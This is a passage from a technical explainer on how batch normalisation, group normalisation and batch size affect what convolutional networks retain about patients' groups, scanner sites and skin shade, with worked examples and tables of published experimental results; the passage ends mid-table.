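In many convolutional networks, the next step after BN is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Because BN determines which values are negative, the ReLU can affect the groups very differently. With $D=2$, $s=1$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, the results are:

| Batch | Positive values in A | Positive values in B | Mean of A after ReLU | Mean of B after ReLU |
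|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% B, B higher | 16% | 84% | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| 10% B, B higher | 42% | 96% | 0.26 | 1.56 |
| 10% B, B lower | 58% | 4% | 0.43 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the ReLU sets 96% of the minority's values to zero. Later layers cannot use this channel to tell those samples apart, although they can still use it to tell apart most samples from the majority. If the channel also responds to signs of a disease, it will mainly help diagnose patients from the majority.

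A ReLU, unlike BN, can destroy information about the group. In the last row, it lowers the highest possible balanced accuracy for recognising a sample's group from this channel from 84% to 77%. In the evenly mixed batch, the figure stays at 84% because zero is halfway between the groups. The network may still retain the lost information in another channel. For instance, if a second channel computes the same feature with the opposite sign, subtracting its ReLU output from the first channel's restores every value.

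The learned shift $\beta$ can move the cut-off. If $\gamma$ is positive, the ReLU lets an input through when

$$x>\mu-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,\sigma .$$

*Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* proves the corresponding result for whole layers and for a broader family of functions that includes ReLU. The cut-offs depend on the centre and spread of the batch, but not on the preceding layer's bias, the constant it adds to each channel. Training usually starts with $\beta=0$, so each cut-off initially passes through the centre of the batch, which is close to the average member of the majority when the minority is 10% of the batch. To move the cut-off midway between the groups when B is higher, the network would have to learn a $\beta$ of about $-0.69\gamma$.

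### Why BN cannot destroy group information

For a fixed batch, BN computes $y=ax+b$ in each channel, with

$$a=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},\qquad b=\beta-a\mu .$$

As long as $\gamma$ is not zero, the original value is $x=(y-b)/a$. Any rule that identifies the group from the original features therefore also works on the normalised ones after inverting BN. This holds for rules of any complexity and groups with any distribution, not just thresholds and normal distributions. If $\gamma$ is zero, the channel has the same value for every sample, so it loses the group difference along with all other information.

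Batch normalisation was designed partly to preserve information. Ioffe and Szegedy objected to earlier methods that computed statistics from a single sample, because those methods discarded the absolute scale of the features.

The same argument applies to mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. A feature with $D=2$ and $s=1$ provides about 0.49 bits, out of a possible 1 bit, about which of two equally common groups a sample belongs to. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) proves that mutual information stays the same under any continuous transformation that gives different inputs different outputs. BN is such a transformation, so the normalised feature still provides about 0.49 bits. Transformations that merge inputs, such as a ReLU, can reduce mutual information but never increase it.

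The difference between groups also remains when the layer uses running statistics, because they only make $a$ and $b$ constant. During training, $a$ and $b$ vary from batch to batch. In random batches, this makes the groups slightly harder to tell apart, because later layers receive the normalised features without the statistics that produced them. The variation cancels the offset between groups only in extreme cases, such as when each batch comes from a single group, and only during training.

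A layer has to treat the groups in a mixed batch differently to align them. *GroupMixNorm Layer for Learning Fair Models* (Pandey, Rai and colleagues, 2023) introduces GroupMixNorm, a layer that does this during training to reduce bias. It standardises each group with that group's own mean and standard deviation, then gives both groups a common mean and spread. In the running example, a value of 0 from A and a value of 2 from B would become the same number, because each is its group's average. BN cannot do this, because it has no access to the group label and always gives 0 and 2 different outputs.

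### Several channels and whitening

Groups can be easier to tell apart with several channels than with any one of them. Suppose one channel has a gap of 1 between the group means and a second has none. Within each group, both channels have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because both respond to the overall brightness of a scan. A classifier that uses only the first channel is correct 69% of the time. Subtracting 0.8 times the second channel from the first removes the shared variation and reduces the within-group standard deviation to 0.6. The gap is still 1, so the standardised gap rises to 1.67 and the accuracy to 80%. BN changes the scale of both channels, but a later layer can adjust its weights to compute the same combination.

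The general formula for the standardised gap $\Delta$ uses the vector $\delta$ of mean differences in all channels and the matrix $S$ of within-group variances and covariances:

$$\Delta^2=\delta^{\top}S^{-1}\delta .$$

Any invertible matrix $W$ changes $\delta$ to $W\delta$ and $S$ to $WSW^{\top}$. The factors of $W$ then cancel:

$$(W\delta)^{\top}(WSW^{\top})^{-1}(W\delta)=\delta^{\top}S^{-1}\delta .$$

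This also settles the case of whitening, a stronger form of normalisation that removes correlations between channels as well as giving each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (2018) whitens a whole batch at once. It scales the features along the directions in which they vary independently, then rotates them back to the original axes. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the batch, with these directions in the columns of $V$ and their variances in the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, the formula is

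$$\hat{x}=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu),\qquad \Sigma^{-1/2}=V\Lambda^{-1/2}V^{\top}.$$

Provided that no direction has zero variance, whitening is invertible, so $\Delta$ stays at 1.67 in the two-channel example.

Whitening each data source separately can align the sources' means and covariances, but whitening them together with one shared transformation cannot. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation using Feature-Whitening and Consensus Loss* (2019) argues that standardisation is not enough to align sources because it leaves correlations in place, and instead whitens each source separately.

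However, a network may be unable to use information that is still present in the data. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) studies networks whose first layer connects every input to every unit and starts from weights with no preferred direction. It proves that such a network can generalise only from the overlaps between samples. The overlap between two samples is calculated by multiplying them feature by feature and adding up the results.

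If there are at least as many features as samples, whitening the whole dataset makes all sample vectors the same length and at right angles to each other. Two scans from the same hospital are then as far apart as two from different hospitals, so the network cannot learn to recognise the hospital in new scans. It cannot learn to recognise the disease either, because whitening erases all similarities between scans, not only those due to the hospital. Wadia and colleagues expect the effect to be minimal when there are many more samples than features.

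### Changes in what the network learns

So far we have assumed that the features entering BN are fixed. But BN also affects which features the network learns during training, so a network trained with BN may contain more or less group information than one trained without it, even though BN itself removes none.

Wadia and colleagues show how this can happen in a linear model trained to minimise squared error. After time $t$, the weight for a direction with variance $\lambda$ has covered a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of the distance to its best value. Suppose signs of disease vary with $\lambda=4$ and traces of the scanner with $\lambda=0.25$. At $t=0.5$, the model has learned 86% of the weight for the disease and 12% of the weight for the scanner. After whitening, both directions have a variance of 1, and the model has learned 39% of each weight by the same time. If training stops at this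 point, the whitened model relies more on the scanner than the unwhitened one does. If the scanner had the larger variance instead, whitening would reduce the model's reliance on it.

This model only suggests why the effect could go either way, because BN equalises variance across channels but not across all directions, and a deep network is not linear. In experiments, Lu and colleagues measured less dependence on metadata with BN than without normalisation for artificial images, but more for photographs of faces.

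Differences between groups can also grow from one layer to the next. If 16 channels each have a standardised gap of 0.5 and vary independently within each group, their sum has a standardised gap of 2. A single later channel can therefore separate the groups much better than any earlier one, although the layer as a whole has gained no information.

Zając, Żołna and Jastrzębski (2019), in *Split Batch Normalization*, observed a difference of this kind in a 28-layer network. They trained it on labelled upright photographs and unlabelled photographs rotated by 90 degrees. Just before the last BN layer, the two sets had clearly different feature means, even though the earlier BN layers had normalised them with shared statistics. The mismatch also reduced accuracy in a network without BN layers, so BN was not the root cause.

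Training can close a gap if the network learns features with $D=0$ or sets $\gamma$ to zero in the channels that differ. But BN does not push the network to do either, and an ordinary training objective rewards only correct labels. If group membership helps predict the label, reducing the gap can increase the training error.

### When the measurement changes but the information does not

Batch normalisation (BN) can change the squared distance correlation (dcor²) even if the features stay the same, because channels with larger values contribute more to the distances between samples.

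Suppose one channel is 0 for every sample in group A and 1 for every sample in group B, while a second channel is 0 or 10 at random, regardless of group. With equally large groups, dcor² between the two features and the group is only about 0.05, because the random channel dominates the distances between samples. BN turns the values in both channels into −1 and 1, which raises dcor² to 0.68. If the scales are reversed, so that the group channel is 0 or 10 and the random channel is 0 or 1, BN lowers dcor² from almost 1 to 0.68. In both examples, the group channel identifies every sample's group with certainty, before and after BN.

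*Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2008) noted that distance correlation is not invariant under all affine transformations. Dueck, Edelmann and colleagues (2012) explain in *The affinely invariant distance correlation* that it stays the same if all channels are shifted, rotated together or multiplied by one common factor. But BN multiplies each channel by a different factor. Dueck and colleagues study a version that whitens both sets of variables before computing the distances, so it is invariant under every invertible affine transformation, including BN with fixed statistics.

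Mutual information has this invariance too, as *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information* (2017) points out, but it is hard to estimate. Czyż and colleagues found that, even with large samples, estimates can change under transformations that leave the true value unchanged. A difference in either measure between a network with BN and one without therefore doesn't by itself show that one contains more information about the group.

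## How does batch size change what the network retains about the group?

In a larger normalisation batch, each sample contributes less to the mean, so the mean reveals less about any one member. But if all the samples come from one hospital or one scanner, the statistics of a larger batch describe that source more precisely. Both effects can be calculated for the channel from the earlier examples, which has group means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1 within each group.

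### A sample's own mark on the batch mean

Suppose a batch contains $m$ samples drawn at random from an even mix of A and B, and someone who sees only the batch mean has to guess the group of one particular sample. The other samples have an expected mean of 1 regardless of that sample's group, so the expected batch mean is $1+1/m$ if the sample comes from B and $1-1/m$ if it comes from A.

The sample itself varies with a variance of 1 around its group mean. Each of the others could come from either group, so each has a variance of 2. The variance of the batch mean is therefore $(1+2(m-1))/m^2=(2m-1)/m^2$. The best rule is to guess B if the mean is above 1, and it succeeds with a probability of about

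$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1/m}{\sqrt{2m-1}/m}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2m-1}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve below a point $z$ standard deviations above its centre. With eight samples, $1/\sqrt{15}$ is 0.26 and the guess is right 60% of the time. This falls to 55% with 32 samples and 52% with 128, which is close to chance.

The network gains nothing from this mark in a random batch, because it already has the sample's own value, which identifies the group 84% of the time. The other samples only add noise. A normalised value is positive exactly when the sample's original value exceeds the average of the other $m-1$ samples, and that average varies around 1 with a variance of $2/(m-1)$. If a later layer guesses B for every positive value, it is right with a probability of about

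$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2/(m-1)}}\right),$$

which is 81% for a batch of eight, 83% for 32 and 84% for 128. In random batches, a larger size thus preserves a sample's own group information slightly better, and beyond about 100 samples there is almost nothing left to gain.

### The mark of a shared source

Now suppose that each batch comes from one of two hospitals. Group B makes up 40% of the patients at the first and 60% at the second. The expected batch means are 0.8 and 1.2. Within either hospital, a single sample has a variance of $1+4\times0.4\times0.6=1.96$ and a standard deviation of 1.4, so the batch mean has a standard deviation of $1.4/\sqrt{m}$. A threshold at 1, halfway between the expected means, identifies the hospital with a probability of

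$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2}{1.4/\sqrt{m}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{m}}{7}\right).$$

This figure is 66% for batches of eight samples, 79% for 32 and 95% for 128, because the difference between the hospitals stays at 0.4 while the random variation around it shrinks as batches grow.

| Normalisation batch | Guessing one sample's group from the mean (random batches) | Guessing one sample's group from the sign of its normalised value (random batches) | Guessing the hospital from the mean (one hospital per batch) |
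|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 81% | 66% |
| 32 | 55% | 83% | 79% |
| 128 | 52% | 84% | 95% |

A batch mean cancels differences between patients from one hospital and keeps what they share. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows a related effect. To hide gender, the researchers added random noise to the part of an image's features that carried information about it. A classifier could then recover gender only 52.1% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 63.6% when they averaged five independently noised copies of that part, and to 92.5% with 50 copies, because averaging cancelled the noise and kept the gender information the copies shared.

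More channels help the network identify the hospital only up to a point. Even a network that could count the members of group B in a batch of eight would be right only 71% of the time, because a small batch from the first hospital often happens to contain more of them than one from the second. With 128 patients, it would be right 99% of the time. The many positions in each image do not remove this limit either, since they all belong to the same patient.

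The difference between the hospitals' shares of group B matters even more than the batch size. If the shares were 49% and 51%, a batch would need about 13,000 samples for its mean in this one channel to identify the hospital 95% of the time.

The hospital is a weak predictor of an individual patient's group. Someone who always guessed the hospital's more common group would be right 60% of the time. For a network that already has the patient's own value, knowing the hospital raises the best possible score only from 84.1% to 84.6%. The hospital can be much more useful to the network if it helps predict the diagnosis.

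### A synthetic test with known limits

These calculations concern one layer with fixed features. To find out what a trained network retains, Lu and colleagues generated 2,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, 1,000 in each of two classes. Every image has bright blobs in the upper-left, lower-right and lower-left quarters. The strength of the first two depends on a number $\sigma_A$, and the strength of the third depends on $\sigma_B$. The network should tell the classes apart by $\sigma_A$ alone. The number $\sigma_B$ represents metadata such as skin shade or scanner type.

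In class 1, both numbers are spread evenly between 1 and 4. In class 2, both are spread evenly between 3 and 6. A network that ignores $\sigma_B$ can classify an image with certainty unless $\sigma_A$ lies between 3 and 4, which happens in a third of the images in each class. In that range both classes are equally likely, so half of the guesses are wrong. As Shah and colleagues also derive, the highest expected accuracy is

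$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{3}=\tfrac{5}{6}\approx83.3\%.$$

A network that also uses $\sigma_B$ has to guess only if both numbers lie between 3 and 4. If the two are independent within each class, this happens in a ninth of the images, and the limit rises to

$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{3}=\tfrac{17}{18}\approx94.4\%.$$

A simple rule reaches this limit by adding the two numbers and answering "class 2" if the sum is above 7. In class 1 the sum exceeds 7 in one image out of 18, and in class 2 it falls below 7 equally often. The rule also gives a reference value for the squared distance correlation (dcor²) with $\sigma_B$. Within either class, this is about 0.44 for the sum, compared with zero for a feature that depends only on $\sigma_A$.

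The network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. Lu and colleagues trained it without normalisation, with batch normalisation (BN) in the convolutional layers, and with group normalisation (GN) there instead. They repeated each version 100 times at each of three batch sizes. They then measured dcor² between $\sigma_B$ and the features in the first fully connected layer, averaged over the two classes:

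| Normalisation | Batch size | dcor² with $\sigma_B$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.399 | 94.1% |
| None | 1,000 | 0.464 | 94.1% |
| None | 2,000 | 0.479 | 94.1% |
| BN | 200 | 0.331 | 93.2% |
| BN | 1,000 | 0.289 | 93.5% |
| BN | 2,000 | 0.273 | 93.6% |
| GN | 200 | 0.368 | 94.0% |
| GN | 1,000 | 0.399 | 94.0% |
| GN | 2,000 | 0.435 | 94.0% |

Using $\sigma_B$ can raise accuracy by at most 11.1 percentage points, from 83.3% to 94.4%. All nine accuracies are near the top of this range, so every version used the metadata heavily. The network obtained 97% of the possible gain without normalisation, 96% with GN, and between 89% and 92% with BN.

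The dcor² values diverge as the batch grows. From the smallest batch size to the largest, dcor² rises by 0.080 without normalisation and by 0.067 with GN, but falls by 0.058 with BN. Chance differences between runs cannot explain these changes, because the 95% confidence intervals are no wider than ±0.014.

With larger batches, the BN network's features depended less on $\sigma_B$ overall, but the network relied on this metadata at least as much. As dcor² fell from 0.331 to 0.273, accuracy rose from 93.2% to 93.6%, moving further from the limit for an unbiased network. Since dcor² summarises all 84 features in that layer together, a few of them may have carried the information while the rest carried less.

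### Which part of the trend comes from normalisation?

In networks with no normalisation or with GN, batch size can affect the features only by changing the weight updates during training, so the increases of 0.080 and 0.067 must have arisen this way. With BN, a larger batch also changes the mean and variance that the layer uses.

The BN arithmetic at the start of this section does not predict the fall. With 200 or more random samples in a batch, the sign of a normalised value identifies the group about 84% of the time. Enlarging the batch to 2,000 raises this by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the direct effect of a larger batch is tiny and opposite to the fall. If batch statistics caused the fall, they must have done so by changing what the network learned.

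The largest batch size, 2,000, covers the entire dataset, so the batch statistics cannot distinguish one batch from another. The dcor² of 0.273 at that size must therefore come from the images themselves rather than from other samples. At the smaller sizes, too, dcor² is higher in the networks without BN, where no image can affect how another's features are calculated.

Larger batches also mean fewer weight updates for the same number of passes through the data. One pass through 2,000 images takes ten updates with batches of 200 and one with a batch of 2,000. In the code that Lu and colleagues published, the batch size, the number of passes and the learning rate are separate settings, so increasing the batch size does not automatically change the other two to compensate for the lost updates. Their paper does not give the number of passes for this experiment.

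How much such details can matter is clear from a later repetition by Shah and colleagues, who used 2,048 images and trained every network for 100 passes. They did not test BN, but their results without normalisation cover much smaller batches:

| Batch size | Weight updates in 100 passes | dcor², class 1 | dcor², class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102,400 | 0.408 | 0.388 |
| 16 | 12,800 | 0.420 | 0.397 |
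| 64 | 3,200 | 0.421 | 0.394 |
| 256 | 800 | 0.416 | 0.391 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 0.310 | 0.281 |

The dcor² values hardly change up to a batch size of 256, then drop by about a quarter at 1,024. Lu and colleagues found an increase over a similar range. Balanced accuracy stayed at about 93.8% throughout, so the networks with the lowest dcor² used the metadata as effectively as the others, as in the BN results.

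The drop at 1,024 is about 0.11 in each class, nearly twice the fall that Lu and colleagues observed with BN. A network that shares no statistics between samples can therefore show a larger decline than a BN network. The small number of updates is a plausible cause, because 200 steps leave the features little time to move away from their random starting values. Shah and colleagues did not vary the number of updates separately, so this remains a guess. Whatever the cause, the results without normalisation are not a stable baseline for judging BN.

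### Brain scans from three studies

Vento, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models*, varied the batch size on 1,262 brain scans from the same three studies that Lu and colleagues had pooled, again to diagnose HIV infection and cognitive impairment. The metadata were age, sex and the study that had supplied the scan, which they call the site. (For their own version of the synthetic test, they took the results without normalisation and with BN from Lu and colleagues, so it does not provide independent confirmation.)

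They measured how strongly the network's two final output scores, one for each diagnosis, depended on site, age and sex. They used dcor² for site and the absolute value of an ordinary correlation for age and sex, then averaged over the two scores. Accuracy is averaged over four cohorts: healthy people, people with HIV only, people with cognitive impairment only, and people with both. A network that gave everyone the same pair of diagnoses would score 25%.

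| Normalisation | Batch size | Site (dcor²) | Age | Sex | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.388 | 0.431 | 0.209 | 48.8% |
| None | 80 | 0.402 | 0.461 | 0.259 | 49.7% |
| None | 160 | 0.431 | 0.488 | 0.199 | 45.0% |
| None | 240 | 0.456 | 0.488 | 0.226 | 43.5% |
| BN | 20 | 0.312 | 0.382 | 0.237 | 44.0% |
| BN | 80 | 0.285 | 0.374 | 0.220 | 42.1% |
| BN | 160 | 0.293 | 0.384 | 0.268 | 45.1% |
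| BN | 240 | 0.275 | 0.369 | 0.225 | 42.2% |

Without normalisation, dependence on the site increases at every step in batch size, and dependence on age rises before levelling off. With BN there is little trend. The site value falls by 0.037 overall but rises between batch sizes of 80 and 160, and the age value moves by no more than 0.015. Sex shows no consistent pattern in either network.

Vento and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures, but the values for sex suggest how much variation may be due to chance. Without normalisation, they go from 0.209 to 0.259 and back to 0.199. Given changes of this size, the small fall in site dependence with BN is weak evidence of any effect. The rise in site dependence without normalisation is larger and steadier, and it is in the same direction as in the synthetic test by Lu and colleagues.

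Some dependence on site is unavoidable because the studies recruited different patients. HIV affected 37% of the participants in one study, half in another and none in the third. One study included nobody with cognitive impairment, with or without HIV. Even if a network got both diagnoses right for every participant, its outputs would have an average dcor² of about 0.13 with site, based on the numbers of participants in each cohort. All the measured values are at least twice as high, and the networks were wrong about half the time or more, so correct diagnoses cannot account for all of the dependence.

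Mean age also differed between the studies, ranging from 51 to 75 years. An output that depends on the site will therefore tend to correlate with age, so the rising values for age and site without normalisation are not independent findings.

In this experiment, Vento and colleagues placed BN layers only among the fully connected layers at the end of the network, after the convolutions had extracted their features. Lu and colleagues had normalised the convolutional layers instead. Because of this difference, a weak trend in one design neither confirms nor refutes the trend in the other.

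The number of updates may again have caused the changes. In each round of five-fold cross-validation, the network trained on about 1,010 scans, so one pass takes about 50 updates with batches of 20 but four or five with batches of 240. Without normalisation, accuracy fell from 48.8% with batches of 20 to 43.5% with batches of 240, which would fit with less complete training. In the synthetic test, batch size had a much stronger effect on metadata normalisation (MDN), a correction that estimates the effect of metadata within each batch.

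### Batch size among other training choices

Studies that measured other outcomes have also found small effects of batch size. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained image classifiers on seven datasets with batch sizes from 32 to 1,024. One of their measures was the equalised odds gap, the difference between groups in true positive and false positive rates. With larger batches, the gap narrowed on a dataset of celebrity photographs and one of birds on misleading backgrounds, but widened on two datasets of skin images.

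Tan and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and its learning rate matter more for fairness than batch size does. This makes batch-size experiments harder to interpret, because engineers often raise the learning rate when they enlarge the batch, and may then attribute to the batch a change that the learning rate caused. But if they keep the learning rate fixed, the larger batch may leave the network less thoroughly trained.

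Tang and colleagues tested batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256 in a vision transformer. A second classifier recovered gender from its features 52.8%, 53.3% and 52.1% of the time, and age group 68.8%, 69.3% and 67.6% of the time. These similar results are weak evidence about BN because the method uses noise to hide the attributes at every batch size, and batch size affects it mainly through a fairness penalty that compares the two groups' average predictions within each batch.

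That penalty does share a practical weakness with BN, because it relies on averages estimated from each small batch separately, even when gradient accumulation enlarges the batch used for each weight update. If an attribute divides the training images 77% to 23%, a batch of 64 contains only about 15 members of the smaller group. When the researchers reduced the batch size from 256 to 64, accuracy on the main task fell from 83.4% to 81.5% for this attribute, but only from 93.1% to 92.6% for gender, which was more evenly balanced.

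### How to separate normalisation from weight updates

Wu and Johnson isolated the effect of the normalisation batch by training an image classifier with 1,024 images per weight update in every run and varying only the number of images that BN normalised together, from 2 to 1,024. All the networks therefore received the same number of updates from the same amount of data.

Training error fell steadily as the normalisation batch grew. Wu and Johnson attribute the high error at small sizes to noise, because each image's features depend heavily on the other images in a small batch. Error on new images was lowest with normalisation batches of 32 to 128, apparently because moderate noise helped the network generalise. Wu and Johnson measured only classification error, so it is unknown whether information about groups of people would follow either pattern.

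The same design would work for the synthetic images. A researcher could use all 2,000 images for every weight update, keep the number of passes constant and normalise the images in batches of 8, 32, 200 or 2,000. Any change in dcor² would then come from the normalisation batch. With gradient accumulation, the researcher could instead keep the normalisation batch at 32 and increase the weight-update batch. Lu, Vento and Shah and their colleagues changed a single batch size, which in a standard BN network changes both the normalisation batch and the weight-update batch.

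The choice of normalisation statistics can also affect the measurement. Wu and Johnson trained one network with normalisation batches of two, then tested it with the same weights and several sets of stored statistics. Its error was 35.5% with the running statistics from training. Recomputing the statistics in batches of two lowered the error to 34.4%, and using batches of 100 or more lowered it to 32.0%. Researchers who compare dcor² across batch sizes using running statistics from training might therefore partly be measuring the quality of those statistics.

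None of these comparisons would show whether group information had arrived through the batch, because dcor² measures dependence however it arises. Testing for that requires changing the batch around a fixed sample, at several batch sizes. In the example with two hospitals, an input of 1 becomes on average about 0.14 in batches from the first hospital and −0.14 in batches from the second. This difference of 0.29 doesn't depend on batch size, but the random variation between batches does. Its standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.35 in a batch of eight and 0.09 in a batch of 128. With batches of eight, a researcher would have to average over many batches to detect the shift, and a network would have trouble using it, whereas with batches of 128 it would be clear in most individual batches.

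## How do batch normalisation and group normalisation compare on data about people?

Group normalisation (GN) prevents information from leaking between samples, but each sample still carries information about group membership. Batch normalisation (BN) with fixed statistics keeps all of that information, while GN removes part of it. Which part GN removes depends on how the groups of people differ.

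### What group normalisation removes

For each channel group of an image, GN discards two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation. A difference between hospitals that affects only these two numbers therefore disappears. Suppose hospital B's scanner multiplies every value in a channel group by a positive number $a$ and adds $b$. The mean changes from $\mu$ to $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $a\sigma$. Ignoring the small constant $\epsilon$, GN's output is

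$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},$$

the same as for the original values.

Take a channel group with two channels and two positions in each. In an image from hospital A, the first channel has the values 3 and 9, and the second has 11 and 17. The scanner at hospital B might change this image in two different ways:

| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 after GN | Channel 2 after GN |
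|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 3, 9 | 11, 17 | −1.4, −0.2 | 0.2, 1.4 |
| Hospital B, all values doubled, plus 5 | 11, 23 | 27, 39 | −1.4, −0.2 | 0.2, 1.4 |
| Hospital B, 8 added to channel 1 only | 11, 17 | 11, 17 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

Doubling every value and adding 5 gives a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, but GN's output is still identical for the two hospitals. This channel group therefore gives later layers no information about which scanner was used. BN would keep the difference. If it normalised the two images together, the first channel would average −0.76 in the image from A and 0.76 in the one from B.

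GN removes such a difference whatever its cause. If a disease raised all the values in a channel group by the same amount, GN would erase that sign of the disease too.

### What group normalisation keeps

When the scanner adds 8 to the first channel only, the mean of the channel group rises by 4. Subtracting that mean leaves the first channel 4 higher than at hospital A and the second channel 4 lower, so the relation between the channels still reveals the hospital. GN also spreads the difference to the second channel, which was the same at both hospitals before GN but afterwards averages 0.8 at A and 0 at B. BN normalises each channel separately and would have left the second channel the same at both hospitals.

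Even a uniform change in brightness can produce a difference of this kind. A convolution computes each output as a weighted sum of nearby inputs $u_k$. If a scanner turns every input into $au_k+b$, a filter with weights $w_k$ outputs

$$\sum_k w_k(au_k+b)=a\sum_k w_ku_k+b\sum_k w_k .$$

The contrast $a$ multiplies every channel equally, so GN cancels it. The effect of the added brightness $b$ depends on the sum of a filter's weights. An added brightness of 8 raises the output of a smoothing filter, whose weights sum to 1, by 8, but doesn't change the output of an edge detector, whose weights sum to 0. The last row of the table shows the result when these two filters share a channel group.

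Skin shade is also hard for GN to remove, because it changes some parts of a photograph relative to others. Suppose a channel has the values 0 for the background, 4 for lighter skin and 8 for the white of an eye. GN turns them into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the skin is darker and has a value of 1 instead, GN gives −0.84, −0.56 and 1.40. The skin is no longer halfway between the background and the eye, and a later layer can detect that.

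Smaller channel groups remove more of a shift in a single channel. Instance normalisation, which gives every channel its own mean, would cancel the 8 added to one channel, but it also removes differences in level between channels that may help the network with its task. In Wu and He's ImageNet experiments, the error was 24.2% with 16 channels per group, 25.6% with two and 28.4% with one.

### Site information in rescaled brain scans

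Much of what distinguishes real scanners seems to survive uniform rescaling. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) took brain scans from six sites of an autism study and scaled each scan separately to values between 0 and 1, which cancels any uniform change in brightness and contrast. After shrinking each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 values, Rahbar trained a simple linear classifier to recognise the site. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.95 for site, a balanced accuracy of about 96%, but only 0.33 for sex.

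A classifier recognised the site from the deepest features of untrained neural networks with random weights, scoring 0.92 to 0.99 depending on the architecture. Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features of three networks, two of them trained, left at least 95% of the site score, so these factors explain little of it.

This result does not apply exactly to GN. Scaling a scan to the range from 0 to 1 depends on its most extreme values, so a single very bright point can compress all the others and leave brightness differences that GN might have removed. However, Rahbar did not align the heads or remove the skulls from the images. Head position and framing may have helped to identify the site, and GN preserves such spatial patterns.

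### Three datasets, no consistent order

Lu and colleagues tested what networks actually retain on three kinds of data about people. They measured the squared distance correlation (dcor²) between the network's features and the metadata:

| Data | Metadata | No normalisation | BN | GN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | skin shade | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Brain scans | study that supplied the scan | 0.26 (see below) | 0.30 | 0.34 |
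| Videos of human actions | scene | 0.307 | 0.335 | not tested |

The features depended less on the metadata with GN than with BN for faces, but more for brain scans. Neither layer reduced the dependence below the baseline level in any of these tests. In the synthetic images discussed earlier, both layers reduced it below that level, BN more than GN. The ranking of the baseline, BN and GN was therefore different in each of the three datasets on which Lu and colleagues tested all three.

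GN did best on faces and worst on brain scans. The arithmetic above might have suggested the opposite, because scanners can differ in overall contrast. GN may have removed a difference in contrast without much reducing the total site information, if most of that information lay elsewhere, as in Rahbar's scans. The results also depend on what each network learned, which the formula for a single layer cannot predict.

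### Faces labelled by skin shade

The face experiment used 1,253 photographs of 561 women and 692 men, labelled on a six-point scale from the lightest skin (1) to the darkest (6). The task was to classify each face as female or male. Lu and colleagues started from VGG16, an image network already trained on ImageNet, and added BN or GN to its convolutional layers. They trained with batches of 250 and repeated five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, five times. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

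| Measure | No normalisation | BN | GN |
|---|---|---|---|
| dcor² with shade, women | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.22 ± 0.02 | 0.17 ± 0.01 |
| dcor² with shade, men | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.01 |
| Accuracy, lightest shade | 95.2% ± 1.5 | 96.6% ± 0.6 | 95.6% ± 1.5 |
| Accuracy, darkest shade | 87.6% ± 1.4 | 88.5% ± 1.0 | 89.0% ± 1.6 |
| Average accuracy over the six shades | 93.4% ± 0.7 | 94.1% ± 0.4 | 93.8% ± 0.5 |

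The intervals for the average dcor², each ±0.01, do not overlap, so the order was stable across repeated runs. The difference between BN and GN comes entirely from the women, since both have a value of 0.10 for men. The three versions are much closer in accuracy. GN classified the darkest faces correctly half a percentage point more often than BN and 1.4 points more often than the network without normalisation, but all three intervals overlap. The accuracy gap between the lightest and darkest shades was 7.6 points without normalisation, 8.1 with BN and 6.6 with GN.

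All the runs used the same 1,253 photographs, so the intervals mainly show how much the results vary with the random starting point and the division into folds. A different collection of faces could change the order even where the intervals are narrow.

A leak between samples is unlikely to explain BN's higher dcor², because the other faces in a random batch of 250 carry almost no information about a person's skin shade. GN, which allows no such leak, also had a higher dcor² than the network without normalisation.

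A more plausible cause is that a normalisation layer changes the relative scale of the channels, which can raise dcor² even if the features contain no more information about skin shade. Putting each channel on the same scale and then training a second classifier to predict the shade from the features would have helped distinguish the two possibilities.

Part of the contrast between the three face networks could also come from their starting points. A VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet with BN has different weights from one pretrained without it, and inserting a new layer between pretrained ones disturbs the features at the start of training. In their fairness benchmark, Tan and colleagues found that the choice of pretrained weights clearly affected differences between groups.

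### Brain scans in fixed batches

For the brain scans, Lu and colleagues wanted to diagnose patients at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Because UCSF had few patients with HIV alone, they added training scans from the research institute SRI International and from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). They filled every batch with ten people from each diagnostic category in each study:

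| Study | Healthy | HIV only | Cognitive impairment only | Both |
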